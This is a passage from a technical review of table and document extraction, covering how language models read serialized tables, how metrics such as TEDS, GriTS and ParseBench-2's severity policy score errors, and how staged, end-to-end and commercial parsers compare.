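When asked for the answers, the same models got 49% to 55% right, so they often knew an answer without being able to locate it. Alqurnawi and colleagues report that the advantage of rows over columns is about 1.3 to 2 times for Markdown and images, but their averages give 1.4 times for images and 2.4 times for Markdown.

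They suggest that rows are easier because a row usually describes one whole thing, such as a person or a sale, while a column holds an abstract attribute that is harder to match to the wording of a question. The text layout could explain the Markdown result equally well. A Markdown row has its label and all its values on one line, but the column letter appears only at the top, so the model has to count separators to match a value to its column.

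The JSON result supports the layout explanation. Rows describe whole things in JSON too, so under the first explanation they should still be easier than columns, but they were much harder. If the JSON repeated the column label beside each value, as is usual, models could identify a value's column without counting, but not its row. The near-zero row score could have a more ordinary cause, though, such as models numbering the rows from a different starting point.

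In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) tested layout directly by writing the same table as text in two orders. One version listed the headers once and then went row by row. The other went column by column, with each header at the start of its column. Every table had 256 cells, in shapes from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. Three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters had to find the row that contained a given value and return that row's value in another column.

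Row-by-row text beat column-by-column text by 42 to 54 points on the tallest tables, but trailed it by 35 to 59 points on the widest. The errors also changed with the layout. Given the widest tables row by row, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose a value from the correct row 69% of the time and from the correct column only 4%. Given the tallest tables column by column, it chose the correct column 77% of the time and the correct row 7%.

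Row-by-row text is therefore enough to make a model lose track of the column. Column-by-column text made the models lose track of the row just as readily, so they had no fixed preference for rows. Ma and colleagues conclude that models recover a relation better when its parts are close together in the text. Header position also mattered in a further test, where column-by-column text scored 36.4% with each header beside its own column and 6.0% with all the headers listed at the top. By the same reasoning, writing one record per value should preserve both the row and the column, although the study did not test that form. The tables held random values and the models were small, so the size of the effect on real tables is unknown.

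It is less clear whether rows are also easier than columns in table images. The raster order of the patches could favor rows, as lines do in text, but the advantage of rows was smaller for images, and another result points the opposite way. In *MERIT*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B to extract particular rows and columns from table images. It scored an F1 of 68.0 for columns and 41.2 for rows. Tables often have more rows than columns, which makes the right row harder to pick out when it has no label.

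The order of the rows also affects which cells a model attends to. *From Table to Cell* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,600 questions about tables, along with the cells that matter for each. People marked the cells in 100 examples from scratch, GPT-5 followed these to mark cells on a large scale, and people then checked its choices. Kwok and colleagues scored how well a model's attention separated those cells from the rest, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. They put the rows of each table in five different orders, which doesn't change the answer, and recorded how much the score varied.

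| Model | Average score | Typical variation between row orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.628 | 0.123 |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | 0.639 | 0.123 |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.677 | 0.074 |
| ModernBERT | 0.569 | 0.046 |

Qwen3-VL-8B uses the causal mask described earlier. LLaDA and ModernBERT were trained with attention in both directions from the start, and their attention changed less than Qwen3-VL-8B's. DiffuLLaMA began as a causal model and switched later, and its attention was no steadier than Qwen3-VL-8B's. Kwok and colleagues infer that training in both directions from the start makes attention stable. ModernBERT supports this only weakly, because its score was so near chance that it had little room to vary. The four models also differ in size and training data.

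### Merged cells and hard questions

GPT-5.4's higher score on merged cells than on plain grids, mentioned earlier, comes from *TableVista*, by Yang and colleagues. It tests 29 models on 3,000 questions, with each question's table shown in ten versions. Four versions use different visual styles, such as a web page or a spreadsheet, and four add damage, such as noise or cutting the table into pieces. The other two combine the question and table in a single screenshot or simulated photo.

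The table shows results for the web-page style, with models answering directly, without written reasoning.

| Kind of table | Questions | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple grid | 300 | 73.0% | 52.3% |
| Table with accompanying text | 300 | 86.7% | 58.3% |
| Merged cells or layered headers | 1,000 | 81.7% | 59.7% |
| Long table | 700 | 68.9% | 52.1% |
| Several tables at once | 700 | 61.3% | 53.1% |

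Table size and the need to combine tables seem to hurt GPT-5.4 more than merged cells and irregular headers do. Its score in the third row, which covers irregular headers, is 12.8 points above its score on long tables and 20.4 points above its score on questions that need several tables.

The choice of questions may explain part of this pattern. Yang and colleagues started with about 100,000 candidates and, within each kind of table, favoured questions that needed many steps and several skills. They also wrote new multi-step questions to replace trivial ones. A question about a simple grid therefore had to be hard for some other reason, such as a long calculation. Difficulty also has a larger effect than structure. GPT-5.4 got 93.6% of the easy questions right and 47.0% of the hard ones. Isolating the effect of merged cells would require asking the same question about the same table with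 and without them.

Written reasoning removed most of the errors. Across all ten versions, GPT-5.4 rose from 72.1% to 95.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B from 51.4% to 96.2%. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 43.8% to 86.0%, although this compares two releases of the model, one of which was trained to reason. These gains suggest that the models could usually read the values they needed but could not do several steps in a single direct answer. The easiest way to improve extraction may therefore be to let the model reason before it answers.

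Many of the remaining errors still involve table structure. Yang and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B by hand. They attributed 32% to matching values to the wrong place in the table and 22% to misreading its structure, while 29% came from reasoning and calculation and only 4% from misread text.

Hiding cells that a question did not need helped nearly every model. GPT-5.4's score rose from 73.6% on the complete web-style tables to 84.8% when some cells were blank. Cutting the table into separate blocks lowered its score to 68.8%. A program that passes on only the relevant rows and columns, with their headers attached, might help in a similar way.

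### When the parsed table is already wrong

A language model often receives a table that a parser has damaged, and could in principle notice and repair the damage. Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, tested this with 506 damaged versions of 316 Wikipedia tables. People checked that each table was still repairable and that the original answer still held. Some versions had wrong characters or swapped decimal marks, and others had structural faults such as cells run together or misaligned values.

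The two kinds of movement had very different results. In a sideways shift, some rows slide left or right, so their values fall under the wrong headers. In a vertical shift, some columns slide up or down, so their values fall beside the wrong row labels. If the column for 2025 sales slides down by one row, the sales table becomes:

| Region | 2024 Sales | 2024 Costs | 2025 Sales | 2025 Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
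| North | 10 | 7 | | 8 |
| South | 9 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 11 | 17 |
| | | | 23 | |

Each row looks plausible, and South now seems to have had sales of 12. A reader would notice the error only by reading down the column, where the total is smaller than one of its parts and a stray 23 appears below it.

The next table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly without running code. There are about 60 tables for each kind of shift. For the "warned" columns, the instructions included a warning that the table might contain such faults.

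| Model and input | Sideways | Sideways, warned | Vertical | Vertical, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Markdown | 85.7% | 82.1% | 26.2% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4, image | 69.6% | 75.0% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Markdown | 98.2% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, image | 83.6% | 91.1% | 37.7% | 42.6% |

On undamaged tables in Markdown, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.0%, so both handled sideways shifts about as well as clean tables. Both failed on most vertical shifts, and the warning barely helped. Running code helped more, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 70.5% of the vertical shifts right when it had the warning, the table as a file and a way to run Python. Dutta and colleagues conclude that models tend to assume a table is well formed and either overlook a fault or discard the odd entries.

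The good results on sideways shifts may not carry over to the header errors that parsers make. Many Wikipedia tables mix names, dates and places, and a name under a date header is easy to spot. In a financial table, costs under a "Sales" heading look like any other numbers. When a parser drops the span attributes, the headers move relative to every row, so no row stands out. A language model that receives the broken sales table from earlier is therefore unlikely to notice the error.

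### Passing the image along with the text

A program can guard against this by giving the model both the parsed text and a picture of the table. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on table images, first teaching it to read tables, then to cite the cells it uses, and finally rewarding it for correct evidence and answers. They tested the finished model, MERIT, on five sets of questions and statements about tables.

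| Input | WikiTableQuestions | TAT-QA | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64.7% | 90.2% | 83.4% |
| Image only | 72.9% | 87.6% | 85.5% |
| Image and text | 76.4% | 87.4% | 86.7% |

Adding the image to the text raised the average by 3.3 points, but on TAT-QA, a set of financial questions, text alone did best. In one example, MERIT took values from the wrong group of columns when it had only text, and from the right group when it had the image. The advantage of images also depends on the training. Before that training, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 76.1% from images, while Qwen3-8B, a text model of similar size, averaged 81.6% from text.

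Jiang and colleagues traced the weaker results from images to difficulty finding the values. They paired the same language model with each of two vision encoders and tested both versions on financial questions. The model scored 72.2% with the encoder that had extra training on documents and tables, and 57.8% with the general one. When the researchers supplied the relevant facts as text, the scores were almost the same, at 79.6% and 79.8%.

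Kwok and colleagues built TABALIGN, which lets a model choose between text and images of the table at each step. It uses text by default for looking up and comparing values, and images for steps that depend on layout or when text fails. A separate model first writes a plan that names the columns to consult. Using LLaDA instead of Qwen3-VL-8B as the planner raised average accuracy from 87.75% to 90.62%, but they did not measure how much the choice between text and images contributed.

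They also checked whether Qwen3-VL-8B attends to the image as it begins to answer. Across 30 examples and all 36 layers, attention from the last prompt position to the image tokens was exactly zero. They argue that the visual information has already passed into the text tokens by then. An exact zero is odd because softmax gives every unmasked token a weight above zero, so rounding or an unnoticed mask may be involved. The measurement also covers only the start of a short answer, and a model copying out a whole table may attend to the image at every cell.

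Neither MERIT nor the distortion study tested the case that matters most here, in which a model gets a damaged transcript along with a picture of the original table. Jiang and colleagues did not damage the text on purpose, and the images that Dutta and colleagues used showed the table after the damage. Keeping a cropped picture of each table with its parsed text is easy and gives a model or a person something to check the text against.

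## Score the extraction by the harm its errors do

Most parser scores measure how much the output differs from a human-prepared reference, but the size of that difference is a poor guide to the harm it does. Two tables can differ in dozens of HTML tags and carry the same information, while changing two characters can put every value in a table under the wrong year.

### How TEDS counts errors

Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes (2019), in *Image-based table recognition*, introduced TEDS, short for tree-edit-distance-based similarity. TEDS treats an HTML table as a tree, in which the table contains rows and the rows contain cells. It finds the cheapest set of edits that turns one tree into the other and divides the cost by the size of the larger tree:

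```
TEDS(A, B) = 1 − EditDist(A, B) / max(|A|, |B|)
```

Here |A| is the number of nodes in tree A, counting the table, its rows and its cells. The edits have these costs:

- Inserting or deleting a node costs 1.
- Replacing a node costs 1 if the old or the new node is not a td, HTML's tag for an ordinary cell.
- Replacing one td with another costs 1 if their rowspan or colspan differs.
- If the spans match, the cost is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the longer text.

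Zhong and colleagues call the last cost a similarity, but it must be a distance, because replacing a cell with an identical one should have a cost of zero.

The small sales table has 1 table node, 5 rows and 22 cells, or 28 nodes. If a parser drops its three span attributes, three cells each add 1 to the edit distance, and the score is 1 − 3/28 = 0.893. If a parser instead keeps the structure but swaps the headings "2024" and "2025", each heading has one wrong character out of four and adds 0.25. The score is then 1 − 0.5/28 = 0.982, although all 12 values are under the wrong year. TEDS-S, which *Improving Table Structure Recognition with Visual-Alignment Sequential Coordinate Modeling* (2023) proposed under the name S-TEDS, compares only structure, so this table scores 1.0.

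Both errors mislead someone who looks up North's 2025 sales, which are 12. The table without spans gives 7 and the one with swapped years gives 10, but TEDS deducts six times as much for the lost spans. It also gives the swapped years the same score as a single misread digit that turns the 12 into 13. (Zhong and colleagues' trees have two more nodes, for the table's head and body. Counting them changes the scores only slightly, to 0.900 and 0.983.)

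Harmless differences can also lower the TEDS score. If the correct answer uses td for the seven column headings and the parser uses th, HTML's tag for header cells, each heading adds 1 to the edit distance and the score falls to 0.75. Zhong and colleagues avoided this in their own data by converting all header cells to td. *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) gives other examples, such as "N/A" in place of a dash, or the command `\alpha` in place of the letter α. A lost decimal point that turns 1.12 into 112 lowers the score very little by comparison.

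TEDS penalizes small text errors lightly by design. An older measure compared pairs of neighbouring cells and required their text to match exactly. When Zhong and colleagues gave each character in a table a 10% chance of being changed, the older measure fell to 19.1% and TEDS only to 93.2%. When they instead moved 90% of the headings in a table's first row down and filled the gaps with blank cells, the older measure stayed at 80.3% while TEDS fell to 34.9%. TEDS therefore detects a scrambled layout well, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the numbers and headings are right.

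### Comparing grids and neighbouring cells

Other metrics drop the HTML tree. Smock, Pesala and Abraham (2022), in *GriTS*, compare the two tables as grids, repeating the text of a merged cell in every position that it covers. Their method looks for the rows and columns of each table that match best, without changing their order, and leaves out any without a counterpart:

```
GriTS(A, B) = 2 · Σ f(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ) / (|A| + |B|)
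```

The sum runs over the matched positions, |A| is the number of grid positions in table A, and f scores each pair of cells from 0 to 1. One version of f compares the cells' text, another their spans, and a third their location on the page. Finding the best match exactly would take too long, so Smock and colleagues match rows and columns separately, and they found that this makes almost no difference in practice. *PubTables-v2* (2025) notes that GriTS ignores header tags, so using `td` instead of `th` doesn't lower the score.

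In the sales table with swapped years, 21 of the 25 positions are correct, and each of the other four has three of its four characters right. The text version of GriTS gives (21 + 4 × 0.75)/25 = 0.96, and the span version gives 1.0.

*PulseBench-Tab* (Pandey, Manchkanti and colleagues, 2026) returns to neighbouring cells with a metric called T-LAG. It links every cell to the cell on its right and the cell below, pairs the links in the output with those in the correct table, and computes an F1. T-LAG raises the similarity of the two texts to the seventh power, so a cell that is 90% right counts as only 0.478. Pandey and colleagues defend this penalty by arguing that a nearly correct number in a financial filing is unusable. Exponents of 8, 9 and 11 gave the same ranking of systems, but they did not report a ranking for an exponent below 7.

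Swapping the years leaves only two of the sales table's 37 links without a perfect match, the link from "Region" to "2024" and the one from "2024" to "2025". The four links from the years down to "Sales" and "Costs" still match perfectly, because each year has both words beneath it. No link joins a year to the values further down. T-LAG is therefore 0.950, the lowest of these scores, even though the error makes every value wrong.

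| Score | Sales table with the years swapped |
|---|---|
| TEDS | 0.982 |
| TEDS-S | 1.0 |
| GriTS, spans | 1.0 |
| GriTS, text | 0.96 |
| T-LAG | 0.950 |

How a benchmark counts missing tables also affects its ranking. Pandey and colleagues, two of whom work for the parser company Pulse AI, average each system's score only over the tables for which it returned something. The commercial parser Reducto, in its agentic mode, returned nothing for 21.2% of the tables and came fourth with 0.795. If each missing table counted as zero, its average would be about 0.63, and it would come sixth.

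### Scoring the reading order

The edit distance used earlier for reading order works like the one for text, but compares blocks instead of characters. On the six-block page, the correct order is L1 L2 L3 R1 R2 R3, and reading straight across gives L1 R1 L2 R2 L3 R3. Correcting that order takes at least four block edits, so the edit distance is 4/6 = 0.67, where 0 is perfect.

Kendall's tau is the number of block pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, so 1 is perfect and −1 is a complete reversal. Six blocks form 15 pairs. Reading across the columns reverses three of them, by putting R1 before L2 and L3, and R2 before L3, so tau is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

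Another mistake shows how poorly these numbers can reflect the harm. Suppose a parser reads the right column before the left, each from top to bottom. Only the transition between the columns is wrong, and a reader can follow each half of the article.

| Output | Edit distance | Kendall's tau | Blocks followed by the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0 of 5 |
| Right column first | 1.0 | −0.2 | 4 of 5 |

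Edit distance and tau both give the readable version a worse score. Counting the blocks that lead to the correct next block, as Hakim and colleagues did for lines, ranks the two outputs by how well a person could read them. However, a wrong next block counts the same whether it is nearby or on the far side of the page.

Doulcet and colleagues found a similar reversal with edit distance on text. On one page, an output that moved a sidebar scored 63.8 out of 100, and an output that deleted the sidebar scored 81.9. Edit distance counts a move as a deletion plus an insertion, so it penalizes moving text about twice as much as losing it.

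### Deciding the penalties first

For ParseBench-2, Doulcet and colleagues first wrote a policy with four severity levels to set the penalty for each error, then built metrics based on it.

| Level | Meaning | Required drop, out of 100 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Can mislead a reader | At least 10 | Wrong digit, values shifted by one row, lines joined across columns |
| Major | Leaves a visible gap | At least 5 | Missing values, lost spans, paragraphs in the wrong order |
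| Minor | Keeps the meaning | 1 to 25 | Reworded column heading, blank row added |
| Benign | Changes only the form | 0 | Extra HTML markup, dash in an empty cell |

On the six-block page, the policy treats reading straight across as a critical error because it splices sentences together. Doulcet and colleagues list reading the columns in reverse order as debatable and leave it out of their tests.

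Each test of the policy makes one change to a correct output, such as swapping two column headings or writing a table with different tags. A coding agent revised the metrics until the score drops came close to those the policy required, and people reviewed its changes. An early version of the table metric, for example, treated a stray decimal point in a heading (3.5 instead of 35) as a change of wording. This error lowered the score by at least ten points on 56% of tables before the revision and on 98% after it.

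The table metric turns each value into a record with its full row and column headers, so North's 2025 sales become (North; 2025 / Sales; 12). Swapping the years changes all 12 records. HTML and Markdown tables score the same if they produce the same records, whether their headings are merged or repeated.

A second calculation, the severity cap, stops a long, mostly correct page from hiding a serious error. It starts at 100 and subtracts a penalty for each error. The final score is the lower of the content score and the cap. The first error at each severity level counts in full, but on large tables each later one counts as only 80 divided by the number of cells. Five wrong digits in different columns of a 160-cell table count as 1 + 4 × 80/160 = 3 critical errors. Each critical error in a table subtracts 10 points, so the cap would be 70.

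Doulcet and colleagues then measured how well several metrics follow the policy. Each metric starts at 100 and loses points for penalizing errors wrongly and for penalizing harmless changes at all, with the two kinds of violation given equal total weight. A metric that gave every output full marks would score 0.

| Metric, tested on tables | Agreement with the policy |
|---|---|
| ParseBench-2, final score | 87.8 |
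| ParseBench-2, severity cap alone | 87.5 |
| T-LAG | 58.2 |
| ParseBench-2, content score alone | 50.0 |
| ParseBench-1 | −9.7 |

ParseBench-1, the benchmark's first version, averaged GriTS with a comparison of table rows. That average fell in 80% of the cases where the change was harmless, while the new metric fell in none of them. Almost all of the new metric's agreement with the policy comes from the severity cap. Without the cap, the new content score agrees with the policy less than T-LAG does.

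The comparison favours ParseBench-2, because Doulcet and colleagues tuned its metrics on the same scenarios, while T-LAG's developers had never seen the policy. The 87.8 result therefore shows that a metric can be made to follow a stated policy, but it is weak evidence about errors outside the list. The policy is the judgment of a company that sells a parser. Doulcet and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a measurement, and they have not yet tested whether the scores predict mistakes in the programs that use the extracted data.

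Some of Doulcet and colleagues' classifications are open to argument. They count lost spans as major because a reader may notice the uneven rows. In the sales table, though, the loss puts every value under wrong or incomplete headings, and a program that fills out the short rows with blanks hides the unevenness. They also class a table with its rows and columns exchanged as critical in one place and major in another. They leave some common practices ungraded, such as repeating a merged heading in each column, because the severity depends on the use. Users can change the penalties and recompute the scores without rerunning the parsers.

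### Checking one fact at a time

Another approach uses unit tests, which in software development are small programs that each check one property and return pass or fail. olmOCR-Bench, from the Allen Institute for AI, scores parsers by the share of tests they pass. A test might check that the sales table's value for North, 2025 and Sales is 12, or that L2 comes before R1 on the six-block page.

These tests are easy to understand, and a failed test points directly to the error. Their main weakness is that they check only what someone thought to include. A test that checks for "Sales" directly above the 12 would pass even if the years were swapped. In ParseBench-1, 4,864 rules for charts covered only 13% of the plotted values, and some rules gave a neighbouring bar's value as the correct answer.

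Doulcet and colleagues also object that a pass rate gives every test the same weight, so on a page of a US annual report, ParseBench-1 deducted half a point for a misspelled word and the same amount for a wrong revenue share. They add that a strict test can fail an output that gives the correct content in another valid format. Weighting each test by severity and converting values to a standard form before comparing them reduces both problems.

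### Asking a language model to judge

Horn and Keuper gave a language model the correct table and the parser's version and asked for a score from 0 to 10. They told the model to list up to five errors before scoring, and to judge whether someone who saw only the extracted table could work out which headers belong to every cell. To check the method, they had three people rate the same 518 pairs of tables, then calculated the correlation between the automatic scores and the average human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together exactly.

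| Score | Correlation with people | Cost per 1,000 tables |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $7.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.93 | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.81 | $0.28 |
| Mistral Small | 0.76 | $0.28 |
| GriTS, average of spans and text | 0.70 | not given |
| TEDS | 0.68 | not given |

All eight judges beat TEDS and GriTS. The prompt mattered less than the model, but its effects were inconsistent. Leaving out the list of errors lowered one version of Gemma from 0.91 to 0.78 but raised Mistral Small from 0.76 to 0.84.

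The human ratings were not fully independent of the judges, because the rating screen showed candidate differences found by Claude Opus 4.6 to help people spot small errors. Horn and Keuper point out that two models that did not supply hints came within 0.02 of Claude, so the hints gave Claude little advantage. The hints may still have drawn raters' attention to the kinds of error that language models in general notice. The best judges also agreed with one another more closely (0.93 to 0.95) than the people did (0.81 to 0.91), which Horn and Keuper interpret as a sign of shared habits rather than greater accuracy. All the tables came from scientific papers and were on clean, computer-generated pages, with no scans or financial reports.

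A high correlation across good and bad tables doesn't show that a judge can weigh one serious error against another. Doulcet and colleagues tested this by showing Claude Haiku 5.5 a page and two outputs and asking it to choose the better one. It usually preferred a correct output to a faulty one. When both had errors, it chose the output with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons, and it often preferred one of two outputs that differed only in form. They made one judgment per comparison and used a published prompt as is, so a stronger model with a detailed list of severities might do better.

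### Building a small test set

A published score is based on someone else's documents and judgment of which errors do harm. Counting errors by severity on about 100 of one's own pages gives more useful evidence for a particular job.

A useful test set combines 60 pages chosen at random from the documents the parser will process, to estimate its everyday error rate, with 40 difficult pages, such as ten each with merged or layered headings, tables without ruling lines, large tables, and several columns or sidebars. The kinds of difficult table that Xiao and colleagues identified are a good source of further categories. The two groups need separate scores because the number of difficult pages in the test set doesn't reflect how often such pages occur. Anyone who needs a single score can combine the results using weights fixed in advance. ParseBench-2 gives its 500 ordinary table pages half the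 weight and each of its four groups of special cases an eighth, so adding pages to a group doesn't increase its influence.

A random sample of 60 pages can reveal a bad parser, but it is too small to confirm a good one, because even if none of the pages has a critical error, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. If 6 of the 60 contain a critical error, the true rate is probably between about 5% and 20%. With 24 in 240 pages, the range narrows to about 7% to 14%. Two parsers can be compared by running both on the same pages and counting the pages where only one made a critical error. Equally good parsers would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 1 about 2% of the time.

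For each page, a person should prepare the correct answer from the image, because starting from the output of one of the parsers under test would favour that parser. The person need not transcribe everything. For a table, ten values with their complete headers will reveal most structural errors if they include the last column under each merged heading, the last row, and a value beside an empty cell. Checking only the first column of numbers can miss errors. When a parser loses only the widths of the year headings in the sales table, North's 2024 sales are still correctly labelled, but the values further right are not. For the reading order, the person should record which block comes after each one.

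The spot checks in the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* offer a model for the comparison. Alibaba's researchers drew random pages from each group of training documents and compared the transcripts with the images, looking at the text, the alignment of table cells and headings, and the reading order. For data extraction, this list of errors to count is a reasonable start:

| Severity | Tables | Reading order and text |
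|---|---|---|
| Critical | Wrong number, value under the wrong heading or beside the wrong label, missing or invented row, missing table, lost spans if a program will read the table | Lines from different columns joined, missing paragraph, lost "not" |
| Major | Blank where there was a value, two rows merged, missing unit | Paragraphs in the wrong order, footnote in the middle of a sentence |
| Minor | Reworded heading, extra blank row | Spelling mistake |
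| No penalty | Different tags, dash in an empty cell | Different line breaks |

A shifted heading should count as one error, however many values sit below it, and a missing table should count as a failure and stay in the average. The main result should be the share of pages with at least one critical error, which is easier to act on than an average and easier for two people to agree on than an overall score. Horn and Keuper's raters, who had no list of errors, differed by an average of 1.2 points on a 10-point scale.

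A script or language model that counts the errors needs testing first. One test is to make a single change to each of twenty correct answers. Some changes should be harmful, such as swapping two headings, changing a digit or removing a colspan, and the rest should affect only the tags or the line breaks. A usable scorer penalises every harmful change and ignores the harmless ones. It should also give the unaltered answers full marks. If it doesn't, the scorer or the answer needs fixing before any parser's result can be trusted. Reading the lowest-scoring pages by hand will catch further mistakes in the answers, and Doulcet and colleagues did this at least three times for every parser they tested.

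## Choose a parser, including models that reorder what they see

The data may already exist in a form that needs no parsing, which is worth checking before comparing parsers. If they don't, the options are staged parsers, end-to-end parsers and general VLMs, and the best one depends on what the pages contain and how they were captured.

### Look for the data in another form

Many tables in PDFs began as spreadsheets, and the publisher may still offer the original file. A spreadsheet stores each value in a numbered row and column, so nobody has to infer the grid. Merged cells still need care, because spreadsheet programs keep the text of a merged cell only in its top-left position. If someone exports the small sales table as comma-separated text, the header rows come out like this:

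```
Region,2024,,2025,
,Sales,Costs,Sales,Costs
```

Copying each year into the blank on its right and "Region" into the blank below it restores the headers, but only if every blank in the header rows comes from a merged cell.

A tagged PDF is the next best source if its tags are correct. Anyone who plans to rely on them should first compare the tags of several tables with the printed pages.

An untagged PDF may still have a usable text layer, which you can quickly test by copying a paragraph and a table row from several pages. If the characters come out right, the digits need no OCR, and the parser only has to supply the structure. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, use the text layer to check transcripts for training data. They accept a digital page's transcript without further correction only if it passes a set of checks and matches the text stored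 in the PDF. Scanned pages have no original text to match, so they all go through another round of correction.

### Staged and end-to-end parsers

*PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes an upgrade of Baidu's PaddleOCR-VL, the staged parser described earlier. Its layout model, PP-DocLayoutV3, can outline a region with several points instead of a plain rectangle, which helps on curved or tilted pages. After the VLM reads the regions, a small program joins tables that continue on the next page and adjusts heading levels.

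The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) presents a VLM with 0.8 billion parameters that works with the same layout model. The end-to-end OvisOCR2 is the same size and also started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B. This makes them a fairer test of the two designs than most pairs, although their training differed. The table gives scores on OmniDocBench 1.6. Table parsing is scored by TEDS, and a lower reading-order error is better.

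| Parser | Design | Overall | Tables | Order error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | Staged | 96.83 | 95.11 | 0.122 |
| OvisOCR2 | End-to-end | 96.58 | 94.76 | 0.111 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Staged | 96.33 | 94.76 | 0.127 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Staged | 95.75 | 93.42 | 0.120 |
| HunyuanOCR-1.5 | End-to-end | 94.74 | 93.67 | 0.129 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General VLM | 92.91 | 89.15 | 0.165 |

The top scores for the two designs are nearly equal. TeleOCR, with 1.2 billion parameters, scores slightly higher than both at 96.87. The overall score averages text, formulas and tables but leaves out reading order, so a parser can rank first with mediocre ordering. The general VLMs in the comparison are also older than the current ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

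The scores may be similar partly because developers train each kind of parser on the other's output. OvisOCR2 trained on transcripts of real pages from two staged parsers, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and MinerU2.5-Pro, with the blocks in the order those parsers gave. For synthetic pages with several columns, a program wrote out the columns from left to right. OvisOCR2 thus learned its reading order from a layout model and a rule. Xiaomi's labels came from a pool of eight parsers, including OvisOCR2.

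The designs still fail in different ways. If a staged parser's layout model misses a table, the next model never receives it. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* found that, on its own collection of pages with complex tables, the four staged parsers left out between 13% and 17% of the tables, while OvisOCR2 left out 8%. Alibaba built the collection, and one result on the wider set of pages that includes it looks suspicious. MinerU2.5-Pro scored 34.85 on formulas there and 97.45 on OmniDocBench, a gap that a difference in output format could explain. The missing-table rates are therefore a reason to count missing tables in one's own test rather than a reliable estimate.

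An end-to-end parser can stop early or repeat itself on a dense page. Rangapur and colleagues report that current VLM parsers often cut off long tables or drop rows. On images from users of DeepSeek's online service, DeepSeek-OCR 2 repeated itself 4.17% of the time, down from 6.25% for its predecessor.

### Two versions of OmniDocBench

OmniDocBench 1.5 has 1,355 pages. Version 1.6 adds 296 hard ones, with nested tables, dense formulas and unusual layouts. It also changes how the scoring program matches a parser's blocks to the correct ones, so that a parser loses less for dividing the text differently. The same models get very different scores on the two versions:

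| Parser | Overall, 1.5 | Overall, 1.6 | Order error, 1.5 | Order error, 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | 92.86 | 94.18 | 0.043 | 0.135 |
| MinerU2.5 | 90.67 | 93.04 | 0.044 | 0.130 |
| dots.ocr | 88.41 | 90.77 | 0.053 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 91.09 | 90.25 | 0.057 | 0.144 |

Most overall scores rose, while the order errors more than doubled, so comparing across versions would lead to false conclusions. For example, DeepSeek-OCR 2 has a higher order error than OvisOCR2 on version 1.6 (0.144 versus 0.111), but its error on version 1.5 is 0.057, about half of OvisOCR2's on version 1.6.

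### Commercial parsers and general VLMs

ParseBench-2, from November 2026, covers newer commercial systems and their prices. Doulcet and colleagues ran 44 configurations on 4,317 pages and scored each on six skills, weighted equally in the overall score. They work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse, the top-ranked parser. The table shows scores on three of the skills for six of the ten best systems.

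| System | Type | Overall | Text | Tables | Charts | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | Parser | 90.1 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 92.6 | $0.028 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General VLM | 85.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 74.1 | $0.065 |
| LlamaParse (Cost Effective) | Parser | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 73.1 | $0.004 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (low) | General VLM | 84.2 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 68.2 | $0.027 |
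| Reducto | Parser | 83.9 | 81.9 | 84.9 | 89.1 | $0.030 |
| Datalab (Accurate) | Parser | 81.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 67.8 | $0.010 |

The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scored 77.1 overall.

Charts account for about 70% of LlamaParse's overall lead over Claude Opus 5.5. The two are half a point apart on tables, and Claude is ahead on text. For documents that contain only prose and tables, averaging just the text and table scores gives Claude 93.4, LlamaParse 92.5, Gemini 91.3 and Datalab 90.7. Gemini costs less than half as much per page as Claude, and Datalab less than a sixth.

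More expensive parsers don't reliably give better results. Prices for dedicated parsers vary by a factor of 30, and Doulcet and colleagues found that the largest gain in score came from the first step up from the cheapest option on the cost–accuracy frontier. Each later step cost two to four times as much and added a few more points.

A parser can also score high for recovered text despite a serious error. On one page, Mistral OCR 4.1 invented a table of percentages that was not in the document. The text measure from the first ParseBench gave this output 98.6, the same score as LlamaParse's output, which had no invented table. ParseBench-2, which applies the severity policy described earlier, gave Mistral's output 58.7 and LlamaParse's 100.

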